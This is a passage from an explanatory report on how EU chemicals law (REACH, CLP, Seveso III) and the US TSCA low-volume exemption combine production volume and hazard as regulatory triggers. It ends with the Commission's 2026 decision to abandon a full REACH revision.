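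Listing requires suppliers to update their safety data sheets, as AIHA's *Two New Substances Added to European Chemicals Agency's Hazardous Chemicals List* (2026) notes, but it does not ban the substance. According to TurkChem's *ECHA Lists Two More Substances as SVHC* (2026), suppliers of finished goods, which REACH calls articles, must also tell customers how to use an article safely if it contains more than 0.1% of a listed substance by weight, and consumers have a right to ask for this information. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 0.1% applies to each component, so a bicycle with a DEHP-softened handlebar grip is covered even though the grip is a tiny part of the bicycle's weight.

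Producers and importers of such articles must notify ECHA within six months of the listing, but this duty applies only if their articles contain more than a tonne of the substance a year in total.

The Candidate List had 253 entries in February 2026, according to an ECHA release carried by EMSNow, *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List* (2026). Some entries cover groups of chemicals, so the number of substances is higher. One of the two additions that month was n-hexane, a common solvent that can damage nerves after repeated exposure. Article 57 does not name nerve damage, so n-hexane qualified under the equivalent-concern criterion.

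### The Authorisation List and the sunset date

ECHA regularly recommends substances from the Candidate List for the Authorisation List (Annex XIV to REACH), and the Commission makes the final choice. ECHA gives priority to substances with PBT or vPvB properties, widely dispersed uses or high volumes. The Authorisation List, which reached 59 entries in April 2022, is much shorter than the Candidate List.

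Each entry has a sunset date, after which nobody may use the substance or sell it for use, in any quantity, without the Commission's permission. Some uses are exempt, such as intermediates and small-scale laboratory research. Companies that want to continue without a break must apply at least 18 months before the sunset date. DEHP went onto the list in February 2011, with an application deadline of 21 August 2013 and a sunset date of 21 February 2015.

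A substance is listed because of its hazards, but the decision on an application also depends on exposure, benefits to society and available alternatives. Under Article 60, an applicant can obtain permission by showing adequate control, which broadly means keeping exposure below a safe dose. This option is not available for PBT and vPvB substances or for CMR substances with no known safe dose. For these substances, the applicant must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists. ECHA's committees give opinions on both questions, and any permission has a review date. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, but only for the few substances that reach this stage.

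Authorisation also doesn't cover imported articles. After February 2015, a factory in the EU needed permission to put DEHP into a shower curtain, but a retailer could import a finished curtain containing it without permission. REACH therefore requires ECHA to check, after the sunset date, whether the substance in articles still poses a risk that is not adequately controlled, and to propose a restriction if it does. For DEHP and three related plasticisers, this led to a limit of 0.1% in most consumer goods, including imports, from July 2020.

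### Restriction with and without a risk assessment

A restriction can apply to any substance, whether or not it is on the Candidate List. The restriction may ban the substance outright, ban one use, cap its concentration in a product or set conditions for handling it. In its roadmap, the Commission counted 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

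The ordinary route, in Article 68(1), requires an unacceptable risk that needs action across the EU. A member state or ECHA prepares a file that covers hazard, exposure and possible measures. The Committee for Risk Assessment examines the risk, a second committee examines the costs and benefits, and the public can comment on both. The Commission then drafts the restriction, and member states vote on it.

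In 2018 the EU adopted a restriction on NMP, an industrial solvent classified as toxic to reproduction (category 1B). Factories may keep using it if they hold workers' exposure below set levels, including 14.4 mg per cubic metre of air. The hazard is the same in every factory, but whether a factory may use the solvent depends on how much of it workers breathe in or get on their skin.

This method does not suit some substances well, such as PFAS, a family of thousands of very persistent "forever chemicals". They build up in the environment for so long that regulators cannot set a reliable safe level for the whole group. The five countries that proposed an EU-wide restriction in 2023 therefore used the amount released as a stand-in for risk. The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026) that ECHA backed a far-reaching restriction in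 November 2026. The Commission and member states still have to decide.

If a substance meets the criteria for a category 1A or 1B CMR and consumers could use it, Article 68(2) lets the Commission propose a restriction on consumer use without the usual file, risk assessment or two committee opinions. Member states still vote on the proposal. Nobody has to show that consumers' actual exposure is dangerous, or that companies sell more than a trivial amount of the substance.

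The EU uses this route to extend a general ban on selling CMR substances to the public. When a substance receives a harmonised classification in category 1A or 1B, the Commission can add it to the ban's lists. The ban also covers mixtures that contain enough of the substance to be classified as CMR themselves. NMP is also on the lists, so although factories may use the solvent within the exposure limits, shops may not sell the public paint stripper containing 0.3% NMP or more, even for brief use.

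Even this ban exempts some products for practical reasons, including artists' paints and motor fuels, although petrol contains benzene, a category 1A carcinogen. The Commission has also used Article 68(2) for finished goods, limiting 33 CMR substances in clothing, other textiles and footwear from November 2020. It chose concentrations that manufacturers could meet and laboratories could measure. So the Commission can act on the basis of hazard and possible consumer use, but it decides when to act and how strict to be.

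The argument for the shortcut is that consumers rarely wear protective equipment or read data sheets, and that officials would struggle to estimate how millions of households use a product. But the shortcut treats a substance people barely touch the same as one they inhale every day. The quality of the classification therefore matters more under Article 68(2) than under the ordinary route, where a later exposure assessment could still show that a hazardous substance poses little risk.

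### The 2026 simplification agreement

In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to simplify several chemical laws. Parliament adopted the text on 22 October, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026), and ministers followed on 19 November. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reports that publication is due before the end of the year.

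The changes to CLP mostly concern the format of labels and how often companies must update them, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal to simplify requirements for chemical products* explains. They do little to change how companies decide whether a substance is hazardous. The agreement also delays the application of a 2024 revision of CLP from January 2028 to January 2030. The 2023 hazard classes came from a separate act with its own timetable.

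The most important change for classification is a longer deadline for updating labels. When a new evaluation leads to a more severe classification, suppliers will have 15 months to update their labels, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals*. The 2024 revision had set six months. If the paint company learned that its additive caused cancer, customers could keep buying tins without the warning for more than a year. The Commission had proposed "without undue delay", which might have produced faster changes but would have been harder to enforce.

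The agreement also affects cosmetics, in which EU law bans CMR substances unless they qualify for an exception. In September 2025, for example, TPO, an ingredient that helps gel nail polish harden under a lamp, became illegal in cosmetics after the EU classified it as toxic to reproduction. Under the new rules, if no company requests an exception for an ingredient, manufacturers have six months from the start of the ban to stop placing affected products on the market, and shops have 12 months to stop selling them. The old rules had no such transition period. Companies have up to 12 months from the classification to request an exception, and the phase-out does not begin until that request is decided.

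The Commission also wanted to exempt some CMR substances whose classification is based on harm from swallowing or inhaling them, but the European Parliament and the Council rejected the exemption. A substance that causes cancer when inhaled is therefore still banned in skin creams, unless a company obtains an exception for it.

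## Rules that use volume and hazard together

Tonnage determines most of what a company puts in its REACH dossier, and hazard determines most of the controls that may follow, but some rules depend on both. Within REACH, evidence of hazard can bring a requirement forward, and the absence of such evidence can remove one. Volume can also affect how soon officials act on a substance that everyone agrees is dangerous. The EU's law on major industrial accidents sets a separate threshold in tonnes for each type of hazard.

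### Predicted hazard in the lowest band

The paint company's additive is new, so the company needed the full data for the lowest band to register its 8 tonnes. Companies registering some older substances need only physical and chemical data, such as melting point and solubility in water, according to HSA's *Registration*, a guide from the Irish chemicals regulator. They also submit any health and environmental studies they already have.

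Annex III to REACH, *Criteria for Substances Registered in Quantities Between 1 and 10 Tonnes* (2020), determines which older substances qualify. A company must supply the full data if its substance meets either of these criteria:

- Computer models or other evidence suggest that it is likely to be a category 1A or 1B CMR substance, or to be PBT or vPvB.
- It has dispersive or diffuse uses, particularly in consumer products, and the evidence suggests that it is likely to meet the criteria for any health or environmental hazard class.

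A likely carcinogen therefore needs the full data even if it is used only in one sealed factory, while a likely skin irritant needs them only if its uses are widespread. In effect, the threshold for toxicity tests on an older substance is 1 tonne if it looks hazardous enough and 10 tonnes otherwise.

ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) describes several cases. In one, a company sells its substance in a hobby glue, which exposes consumers to it. The company can still submit the reduced data because it has searched ECHA's databases, existing experiments and computer predictions and found no sign of a hazard. In another, ECHA's inventory of suspect substances lists a substance as a possible carcinogen. The reduced data are again enough, because the company has data showing that the substance is not a carcinogen, and the substance has no other sign of hazard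 and no dispersive uses. A company whose substance is not on the inventory must still supply the full data if experience suggests a hazard and consumers use articles containing the substance.

Annex III uses a cheap forecast to decide which substances companies must pay to test more fully. But a substance can look harmless because nobody has studied it. The company also makes the forecast itself, recording its reasoning in the dossier, and has an interest in finding no hazard. REACH offers a small incentive to provide the full data anyway by waiving the registration fee for companies that do.

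In 2009, when the prediction methods were still undefined, Rudén and Hansson warned that companies might test all of these older low-volume substances or none of them. ECHA's inventory later gave companies and inspectors a common starting point. But a missed hazard can still leave a substance without any toxicity data until a registrant reaches 10 tonnes, while a false alarm only requires a company to run a set of basic tests.

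### Earlier deadlines for known hazards

Companies could not have registered every older substance at once, so Article 23 of REACH spread the work over three deadlines.

| Deadline | Older substances due for registration |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | All substances from 1,000 tonnes |
| 30 November 2010 | Substances very toxic to aquatic life, with possible long-term effects, from 100 tonnes |
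| 30 November 2010 | CMR substances in today's categories 1A and 1B, from 1 tonne |
| 31 May 2013 | All other substances from 100 tonnes |
| 31 May 2018 | All other substances from 1 tonne |

A company that made 2 tonnes of a known carcinogen a year had to register it by the same date as a company that made 5,000 tonnes of a harmless salt. A company that made 2 tonnes of a substance with no such classification had another seven and a half years.

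Hazard changed the registration deadline but not the list of tests. A company with 2 tonnes of a carcinogen still had to supply only the data for the lowest tonnage band. The early deadline also depended on an existing classification, so it did not speed up the registration of unrecognised carcinogens. It suited its purpose of giving officials the available information on the worst known substances first.

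### Exposure assessments and follow-up tests

At 12 tonnes, the paint company has to write a chemical safety report that assesses the additive's hazards. *Chemical safety report and duty to apply and recommend risk reduction measures* (2016), Article 14 of REACH, also requires an exposure assessment only if the hazard assessment finds that the substance is PBT or vPvB or meets the criteria for one of the listed hazard classes.

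The list covers most hazards, including flammability, skin irritation, cancer and harm to aquatic life. It leaves out a few, such as corrosion of metal and narcotic effects. A vapour classified only for causing drowsiness therefore does not require an exposure assessment.

If tests show that the additive causes skin allergies, the company has to describe how people make, spray and dispose of the paint, estimate how much additive reaches them, and judge whether the risk is under control. If the company finds none of the listed hazards, it can stop after the hazard assessment.

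But the company knows only that it has found no hazard. Rudén and Hansson showed that the standard data at 10 tonnes are enough to classify a substance for irritation and acute poisoning, but not for cancer. A company whose additive slowly causes tumours may therefore have no reason to study how much of it painters inhale.

Lawmakers left open whether safety assessments should start below 10 tonnes. *Article 138* (reachonline.eu) required the Commission to review this by June 2014 for category 1A and 1B CMR substances and by June 2019 for the rest, so hazard again determined which substances came first. The threshold has stayed at 10 tonnes.

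A test result can also trigger the next test, as with the bacterial mutation test. Rudén and Hansson explain that under the classification rules in force in 2009, officials could classify a substance as a mutagen only on evidence from people or live animals. The first tests that REACH requires use bacteria or cells, so a positive result could not produce a classification by itself, and the hazard would remain unconfirmed unless someone ran an animal study. At the time, REACH required only that further animal studies "shall be considered" after a positive result at 10 tonnes, so a company could consider a study and decide against it.

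Follow-up testing fits the effort to the evidence better than tonnage alone does, but it cannot begin without a first test.

### Substances of very high concern

Officials have already established the hazard of substances on the Candidate List, and volume has other uses, such as limiting the number of notifications ECHA receives about finished goods containing them. Companies must notify ECHA only when a substance exceeds both the 0.1% concentration limit and the one-tonne yearly limit.

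Suppose a company imports 120,000 plastic housings a year, each weighing 100 grams and containing 10% of a listed flame retardant:

120,000 × 0.1 kg × 10% = 1,200 kg

The company has to notify ECHA. It would not have to if it imported only 80,000 housings, because they would contain only 800 kg of the flame retardant. It would also not have to if it imported 2,000 tonnes of housings containing 0.06%, although these would also hold 1,200 kg. The concentration limit excludes goods with only traces of the substance, and the tonnage limit excludes small importers. Companies are also exempt if they can rule out exposure during use and disposal, or if someone has already registered the substance for the same use.

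Volume also helps decide which substances go onto the Authorisation List first. Article 58 ties the number of additions to ECHA's capacity to handle applications, so the candidates have to be ranked. If companies use 5,000 tonnes of one reproductive toxicant in hundreds of workshops and 2 tonnes of another in a single plant, listing the first is likely to prevent more harm for the same administrative effort.

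Volume affects only a substance's place in the queue, since the controls that follow apply to any quantity. A dangerous substance sold in small amounts may therefore stay in the queue for years while people continue to work with it.

### A separate threshold for each hazard

The Seveso III Directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), covers fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial sites. It is named after Seveso, an Italian town contaminated by a cloud containing dioxin after a 1976 accident at a nearby chemical plant. Unlike REACH, it counts the largest quantity of a substance present, or likely to be present, on a site at any one time. A plant that uses 1,000 tonnes a year but never stores more than 4 tonnes at once counts as having 4 tonnes.

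The directive uses CLP's hazard categories and sets two thresholds for each one it covers. Operators at or above the lower threshold must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Operators at or above the upper threshold must also produce a detailed safety report and emergency plans. Some substances have their own thresholds, which replace those for their categories. The table gives examples from the directive as of the end of 2020.

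| Substance or hazard category | Lower threshold (tonnes) | Upper threshold (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Acute toxicity, category 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Acute toxicity, category 2 | 50 | 200 |
| Flammable liquids, categories 2 and 3, in ordinary conditions | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Aquatic toxicity, acute 1 or chronic 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Hydrogen sulphide | 5 | 20 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
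| Petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |

These numbers let the authorities compare very different stocks. A site comes under the directive if it holds 5 tonnes of hydrogen sulphide, 50 tonnes of ammonia or 2,500 tonnes of petrol. Under REACH's tonnage bands, by contrast, a tonne counts the same whatever the substance.

If the thresholds applied only to individual substances, an operator could store many dangerous chemicals just below their limits and avoid the directive. The directive therefore adds fractions:

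q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of a substance on the site and Q is its threshold. Suppose a site holds 3 tonnes of hydrogen sulphide and 25 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia. For the lower tier, the sum is:

3/5 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The directive covers the site, although neither substance reaches its own threshold. With the upper thresholds, the sum is 3/20 + 25/200 = 0.275, so the operator does not have to meet the upper-tier requirements.

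Operators must make this calculation separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. The two gases go into the same sum because both are toxic when inhaled. If the site instead held 3 tonnes of a poison with a 5-tonne threshold and 25 tonnes of a purely oxidising liquid with a 50-tonne threshold, the sums would be 0.6 for health and 0.5 for physical hazards, and the directive would not apply. Separate sums make sense for harms that do not combine, but an oxidiser could feed a fire that releases the poison.

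Operators can also leave a substance out of the calculation if the amount present is no more than 2% of its threshold and is stored where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For ammonia, 2% of the lower-tier threshold is 1 tonne.

Because the thresholds depend on CLP classifications, a change in classification can by itself bring a site under the directive. Suppose an operator stores 30 tonnes of a substance in category 2 for acute toxicity, below the 50-tonne threshold. If new evidence puts the substance in category 1, the same 30 tonnes exceed the upper threshold of 20 tonnes. When the European Commission proposed the directive, it recognised that reclassification would automatically change the law's scope. It also proposed a way to correct Annex I if reclassification brought in substances that could not cause a major accident or left out others that could.

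After an accident, however, *Directive 2012/18/EU* requires a report to the Commission on the basis of either quantity or consequence. Member states must report any fire, explosion or accidental discharge involving at least 5% of a substance's upper threshold. That 5% is 10 tonnes for ammonia but only 37.5 kg for phosgene. They must also report a major accident that kills someone, even if the quantity was smaller.

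### The US low-volume exemption

In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act normally requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. EPA then decides whether the chemical is likely to pose an unreasonable risk. Companies that plan to make only small amounts can apply for a low-volume exemption, which has a 30-day review. In 1995, EPA raised the limit for this exemption from 1,000 kg to 10,000 kg a year.

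eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year*, as in force in July 2026, requires EPA to refuse the exemption, even for a small volume, if it finds that the substance may cause serious health effects or significant environmental damage. EPA assumes that the company will make the full 10,000 kg a year unless the company commits to a lower limit.

The rule also accounts for companies' combined volume, whereas REACH counts each company's tonnes separately. If a second company applies to make the same substance, EPA can approve the application only if the total exposure and release from the combined volume would not pose an unreasonable risk.

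A company can also qualify for an exemption at any volume by showing that exposure will be very low. Among other conditions, workers and consumers must have no skin contact with the substance, and people must not take in more than 1 milligram a year through drinking water. This exemption uses evidence about exposure instead of treating volume as a proxy for it, but it is harder to obtain because the company has to know where the substance will go.

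EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) made PFAS ineligible for both exemptions, starting in January 2025. It also formally excluded PBT substances if EPA expects releases and potentially unreasonable exposures, as EPA had done in practice for years. EPA refused all eight low-volume applications for PFAS that it reviewed between 2021 and the 2024 rule. It considered all eight substances, or their breakdown products, to be PBT, but noted uncertainty in five cases.

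In the rule itself, EPA wrote that excluding PFAS from the volume exemption was "not based on hazard or risk" but on its experience of reviewing these substances. It expected that 30 days would usually be too short to establish that a PFAS was safe enough, because the chemistry is complex and data are scarce. Under the exemption, it also could not order tests or impose the restrictions available after a full review. EPA's announcement, however, presented the rule as protection from unsafe new PFAS, which suggested that the exemption was withdrawn because of hazard.

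Some commenters objected that PFAS vary too much to treat as one group. EPA agreed that it should generally judge their risks individually or in groups with similar properties, but said it was only sending them to the longer review. A maker of a new PFAS can still get approval, and EPA did not revoke the exemptions it had already granted.

Molecular structure triggers the longer review. EPA defines PFAS by three arrangements of carbon and fluorine atoms and excludes some fluorinated substances that are less likely to persist in the environment. A company can check its molecule against the definition before running any test. Annex III also uses structure to help decide which substances need closer study, but it relies on a company's prediction rather than a fixed definition like EPA's.

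### Four ways to combine the triggers

A rule's mistakes depend on how it combines volume and hazard. Suppose a volume condition catches 80% of the substances that most need attention, a hazard condition catches 70%, and the two conditions miss substances independently. A rule that requires both conditions catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of these substances, while one that requires either catches 1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 94%.

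The opposite holds for harmless substances. If the volume condition covers 40% of them and the hazard condition wrongly flags 10%, a rule that requires both affects 4%, while a rule that requires either affects 46%. Requiring both therefore makes more sense when the duty is expensive and a missed substance would do limited damage.

These figures are invented, and for chemicals the two conditions' mistakes are often related. Low sales are one reason a substance goes unstudied, so if the volume condition misses a dangerous substance, the hazard condition is more likely to miss it too. A rule that applies when either condition is met would then catch fewer than 94% of dangerous substances.

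The table sorts the rules by how they combine volume and hazard. A rule for AI could combine training compute and capability tests in any of the same ways.

| Form | Examples | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard lowers the threshold | Annex III, the 2010 registration deadline, follow-up tests, Seveso III categories | Reaches small amounts of the most dangerous substances | Someone must first know or predict the hazard |
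| Volume ranks known hazards | Priority for the Authorisation List | Directs limited staff to the most widely used substances | Substances with small sales may wait for years |
| Both are required | Exposure assessment from 10 tonnes, notification of listed substances in articles | Avoids work where harm seems unlikely | A substance escapes if it fails to meet either condition |
| Either suffices | Reports of Seveso accidents, full US review for high volume or serious hazard unless the low-exposure exemption applies | One condition can catch what the other misses | Affects more harmless substances |

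## What tonnage bands miss

The paint company could keep its output at 8 tonnes a year and lawfully sell the additive for decades, and nobody would have to find out whether breathing it for years harms painters. Thousands of registered substances are in the same position.

### Substances without long-term data

Botham and colleagues judged whether the tests REACH requires in each tonnage band provide full information, some information or none on eight questions about human health. The questions cover skin and eye damage, allergies, short-term poisoning, genetic damage, the effects of exposure over months, the effects of exposure over many years, cancer, and harm to fertility or children. Information counted as full if it was enough to classify a substance definitively or set a protective dose limit. They then counted the registered substances in each band.

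Only the tests required above 1,000 tonnes cover all eight questions. That band contains 2,335 substances, 19% of the total. The 1–10 tonne band contains 4,901, or 39%. The tests required for these substances provide little or no information about the effects of repeated exposure or effects on reproduction, and the only indication of cancer risk comes from a test for genetic damage.

The percentages imply a total of about 12,500 substances, although the paper refers to more than 20,000. The larger figure may include intermediates, most of which need no standard tests. The 2,335 substances in the top band would be less than 12% of 20,000.

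These numbers also reflect what the law requires, and a dossier may contain more or less than that. Some low-volume substances have extra studies that companies already held, while others lack studies required for their band because companies made a case for omitting them. Some of the 2,335 substances in the top band have never had a cancer study.

Several of the authors work for Syngenta, BASF, Dow and Unilever, which have to pay for safety testing, so they have no obvious interest in exaggerating the gap. They would prefer to close it with more cell tests and computer models, which would probably cost their employers less than more animal studies.

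### Hazards that only larger volumes reveal

A missing study matters most when a classification depends on it. In 2009, Rudén and Hansson examined, for each hazard, what evidence officials needed to classify a substance and at what tonnage REACH would require that evidence. They used the classification rules that preceded CLP, and some of the tests have changed since, but most of their findings still hold.

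| Hazard | Lowest tonnage at which required data could support classification | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Acute poisoning | 1 tonne | Not for older substances with reduced data |
| Skin and eye irritation | 10 tonnes | Now 1 tonne, thanks to tests without live animals |
| Damage from repeated exposure over weeks | 10 tonnes | Only if the company does not omit the 28-day study |
| Harm to aquatic life | 10 tonnes | 1 tonne for substances that need the full basic data |
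| Genetic damage | No fixed tonnage | Needs a positive cell test and then an animal study |
| Harm to fertility or unborn children | 100 tonnes | Only if ECHA approves the tests and the company runs them |
| PBT and vPvB | 100 tonnes | Only if ECHA approves the tests and the company runs them |
| Cancer | 1,000 tonnes | Only if the company has to run a cancer study |

The hazards at the bottom of the table are the ones that can make a substance an SVHC. The law allows officials to control such substances at any volume, but it generally requires companies to look for these properties only at high volumes. Hazard classification can therefore miss hazardous low-volume substances, just as the tonnage bands do.

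People sometimes discover a hazard without any legal duty to test for it. Doctors may notice illness among workers, a university may study the substance, or a company may have tested it for another market. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) gives some idea of how often this happens. At the end of 2019, 5,744 substances had full registrations in the 1–10 tonne band and no registrant above it. Of these, 85 (1.5%) were category 1A or 1B CMR substances. Of the 3,520 substances with registrants both in that band and above it, 209 (5.9%) were CMR substances.

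Known CMR substances were thus four times as common in the group with larger registrants. Low-volume substances may be less dangerous, or they may have been studied less, and these figures don't show which. If both groups had the same true rate, the low-volume group would contain about 340 CMR substances, and companies would have recognised only a quarter of them. A study described in the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) made a lower estimate, predicting more than 100 unrecognised CMR substances in the lowest band. That study had to simulate the registrations because the deadline for low-volume substances had not yet passed.

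Persistence is even harder to identify. Canada reviewed about 11,300 organic chemicals in a programme that ended in 2006. Only 12 had measured half-lives in water, soil or sediment, according to *Prioritizing Chemicals and Data Requirements for Screening-Level Exposure and Risk Assessment* (Arnot, Brown and colleagues, 2012). Officials had to predict the other half-lives from molecular structure. REACH has since produced more measurements, but mostly for substances above 100 tonnes.

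Rudén and Hansson object that regulators treat an untested substance as if tests had found it harmless. They propose a warning symbol for products whose basic toxicity data are missing. The symbol would require no new tests, but it would give companies a commercial reason to run some. It would also appear on many safe products.

### Small quantities, divided markets and polymers

REACH requires no tests below one tonne, although a small amount of a very toxic substance can cause more problems than a far larger amount of a mild one. Rudén and Hansson regard the exclusion as a compromise that made the law easier to introduce. The old rules were stricter for new substances and required some tests from 10 kg. From one tonne, they required the full base set, which the European Commission describes as almost equivalent to what REACH requires only at 10 tonnes.

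The Commission later considered whether companies should write safety reports for unregistered substances. It decided that this would not be useful, because companies have no duty to test these substances and so have no mandatory data to put in the reports.

Tonnage bands also miss the combined tonnage of a substance, because each company counts only its own tonnes. Judging by the Commission's figures, this seldom hides a large total, at least among known CMR substances. Of the 294 CMR substances registered at 1–10 tonnes, 244 have between one and five registrants in that band, so those companies together sell less than 50 tonnes of the substance a year. Only three substances have more than 99 registrants in the band.

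Ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas used to sterilise medical equipment and to make other chemicals, is one of the 294 and has 188 registrants. If each of these companies sold just under 10 tonnes, they would sell nearly 1,900 tonnes between them. The data on ethylene oxide exist anyway, because other companies make it in very large quantities. The gap concerns substances with many small suppliers and no large one, and the Commission's figures do not show how many there are. The figures also leave out every substance whose suppliers all stay below one tonne.

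Companies register a polymer's monomers instead of the polymer, but data on a monomer can be a poor guide to the polymer's hazards. Acrylamide, for example, is a category 1B carcinogen, while polyacrylamide is much less toxic. A polymer could also have a hazard that its monomers lack.

A 2015 study for the European Commission examined whether to register some polymers. It described how other countries register new polymers and how officials might group them by hazard. But REACH would also have to cover polymers already on the market, and the study did not give the Commission enough information to identify the dangerous ones.

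### How well volume predicts exposure

A direct test of tonnage as a proxy would compare companies' volumes with measured exposure. This is rarely possible. Arnot and colleagues cite an estimate that usable monitoring data exist for only 1–2% of the chemicals that have any toxicity data. They therefore used a computer model to estimate how much of each of 12,619 organic chemicals people take in from outdoor air, drinking water and food. The calculation extends the earlier formula for releases by one step:

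amount people take in = yearly volume × share that escapes × share of the release that people take in

With every chemical's release set at 1 kilogram an hour, the share that people took in still varied by seven orders of magnitude, mainly because some chemicals break down quickly while others last and build up in food. At the extremes, releasing 1 kilogram of one chemical would lead to the same intake as releasing 10,000 tonnes of another. REACH's thresholds, from 1 to 1,000 tonnes, span only three orders of magnitude.

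Arnot and colleagues then estimated actual releases from production volumes, using standard EU assumptions about how much escapes. These estimates were the largest source of uncertainty in the results. For a typical chemical, they assumed that the true release could be up to 500 times higher or lower than the estimate. Modeled intake rises in proportion to the release, so a 500-fold error in the release estimate causes a 500-fold error in the intake estimate.

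Tonnage can still help to separate the most widely released chemicals from the least. The estimated releases varied by more than ten orders of magnitude, partly because production volumes differ so much. Tonnage is much less useful for deciding whether a substance at 8 tonnes deserves less study than another at 12.

Arnot and colleagues had to rely on professional judgement for many of the model's error ranges, and about a third of the chemicals had predicted properties outside the measured range. The model also leaves out workplaces, indoor air and direct contact with consumer products, which are how painters and their customers would be exposed to the additive. For those routes, the way people use a product may matter more than persistence. Botham and colleagues expect some low-volume substances to cause prolonged exposure and some high-volume ones to cause hardly any.

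Tonnage bands also do not account for combined exposure. REACH mainly assesses one substance at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, describes a proposal to allow for this with an additional safety factor. If the factor were 5, a safe dose of 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day would fall to 0.04. A more recent version would set a limit for the combined risk and divide it among substances according to how much each contributes. EU law currently requires neither.

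### Cost, animal testing and unnecessary data

Botham and colleagues warn against concluding that companies have failed to properly assess the 81% of substances outside the top band. A substance that never leaves a sealed vessel may not need a cancer study, and few people are likely to be exposed to large amounts of a low-volume substance for years. But they add that the bands leave open the possibility that some have not been adequately assessed. Those substances are hard to identify in the lowest band, because companies there do not have to assess exposure.

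The cost argument is strongest for the longer tests. The European Commission quoted 2020 prices of about €61,000 for a soil degradation study and about €62,000 for a fish bioaccumulation study. If the paint company produced 8 tonnes a year, the two studies together would cost roughly €15 per kilogram of one year's output.

A safety report based on existing data is much cheaper. The Commission examined requiring companies to write one for every CMR substance at 1–10 tonnes. The reports would cost an average of just under €17,000 per substance, or about €5 million for all 294. Of the 929 companies affected, 766 were large and only 84 were small or very small. Preventing two premature deaths or 13 cases of cancer would justify the expense.

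The Commission also argued that the reports would save money for companies that use these substances, because those companies already have to assess risks in their own workplaces. It put the cost of the reports at €1,261 for each user that would have to contribute information, compared with at least €1,500 for a user's own assessment. If that assessment costs €1,500, the supplier's report saves money only if it replaces at least about 84% of the user's work. The Commission also acknowledged that a substance's only supplier might stop selling it.

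Such reports would improve the handling of known CMR substances but do little to find unknown ones. To find those, Rudén and Hansson want companies to supply roughly the data now required at 10 tonnes for all substances from one tonne upwards. This could mean thousands of 28-day studies and reproductive screenings in animals for the roughly 5,000 substances in the lowest band, although companies could avoid some tests by using existing data or showing that exposure is low.

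Botham and colleagues would use cell tests and computer models in the lowest tonnage band. That band has no long-term animal studies to replace, so the new methods would not have to reproduce the results of such studies. The methods would be useful even if they only sorted substances into higher and lower concern. Animal studies are not fully consistent either. In a review that Botham and colleagues cite, repeated-dose studies in adult animals reproduced findings of organ damage 39% to 88% of the time.

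A rough screening method will also raise false alarms, which Botham and colleagues worry could lead to unjustified restrictions. The danger is smaller if a positive result leads only to another test, but somebody has to pay for that test, and it may be an animal study.

### The abandoned revision

In its 2013 review of REACH, the European Commission decided it knew too little about the effects on innovation and competitiveness to propose any change to the lowest band. It then commissioned three studies. One compared six ways of requiring more data and found that all were worth the cost, though it may have underestimated the costs and overestimated some of the benefits. Another estimated that safety reports for low-volume CMR substances would bring a net benefit of about €16.4 million. The last found that every option it examined would give better value than the existing rules.

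In 2018 the Commission still wanted to know whether small companies could afford the extra work. By October 2020 it had the registration data, and its review called safety reports for CMR substances at 1–10 tonnes "highly recommendable". That month the Commission also published its Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, which promised to revise REACH. The plans included more data on low-volume substances and registration for some polymers.

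The Commission postponed the revision several times. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission produced a first version in September 2025, but the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected it on 26 September. IFRA's *REACH revision* (2025), a notice from the fragrance industry's trade association, cites unnamed sources who said the board found both the proposal's justification and the analysis of its effects on competitiveness insufficient.

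In October the Environment Commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told ministers that the Commission had no timetable (Agence Europe, *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*). *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* (Weizman, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the Commission was preparing to change REACH without the European Parliament. On 27 April Roswall told Parliament's environment committee that there would be no legislative proposal. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) quotes her as saying that reopening the law "would not be helpful" when industry needed certainty and predictability.

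The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision, while civil society groups opposed it. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that members of the Commission had held 93 meetings with industry and 14 with civil society, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). These counts do not show why the Commission changed course, but the decision fits its wider shift from environmental goals to competitiveness.

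The Commission can still amend REACH's annexes through a committee procedure, without Parliament acting as co-legislator. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review think it could require more data in the low tonnage bands this way, because the test lists are in the annexes. They point out that annex changes can matter a great deal, as the hazard classes added to CLP in 2023 did. They consider polymer registration ruled out. Annex changes would also not be enough to extend safety reports to the lowest band, as the Commission recommended in 2020, because that would mean amending Article 14, in REACH's main text.

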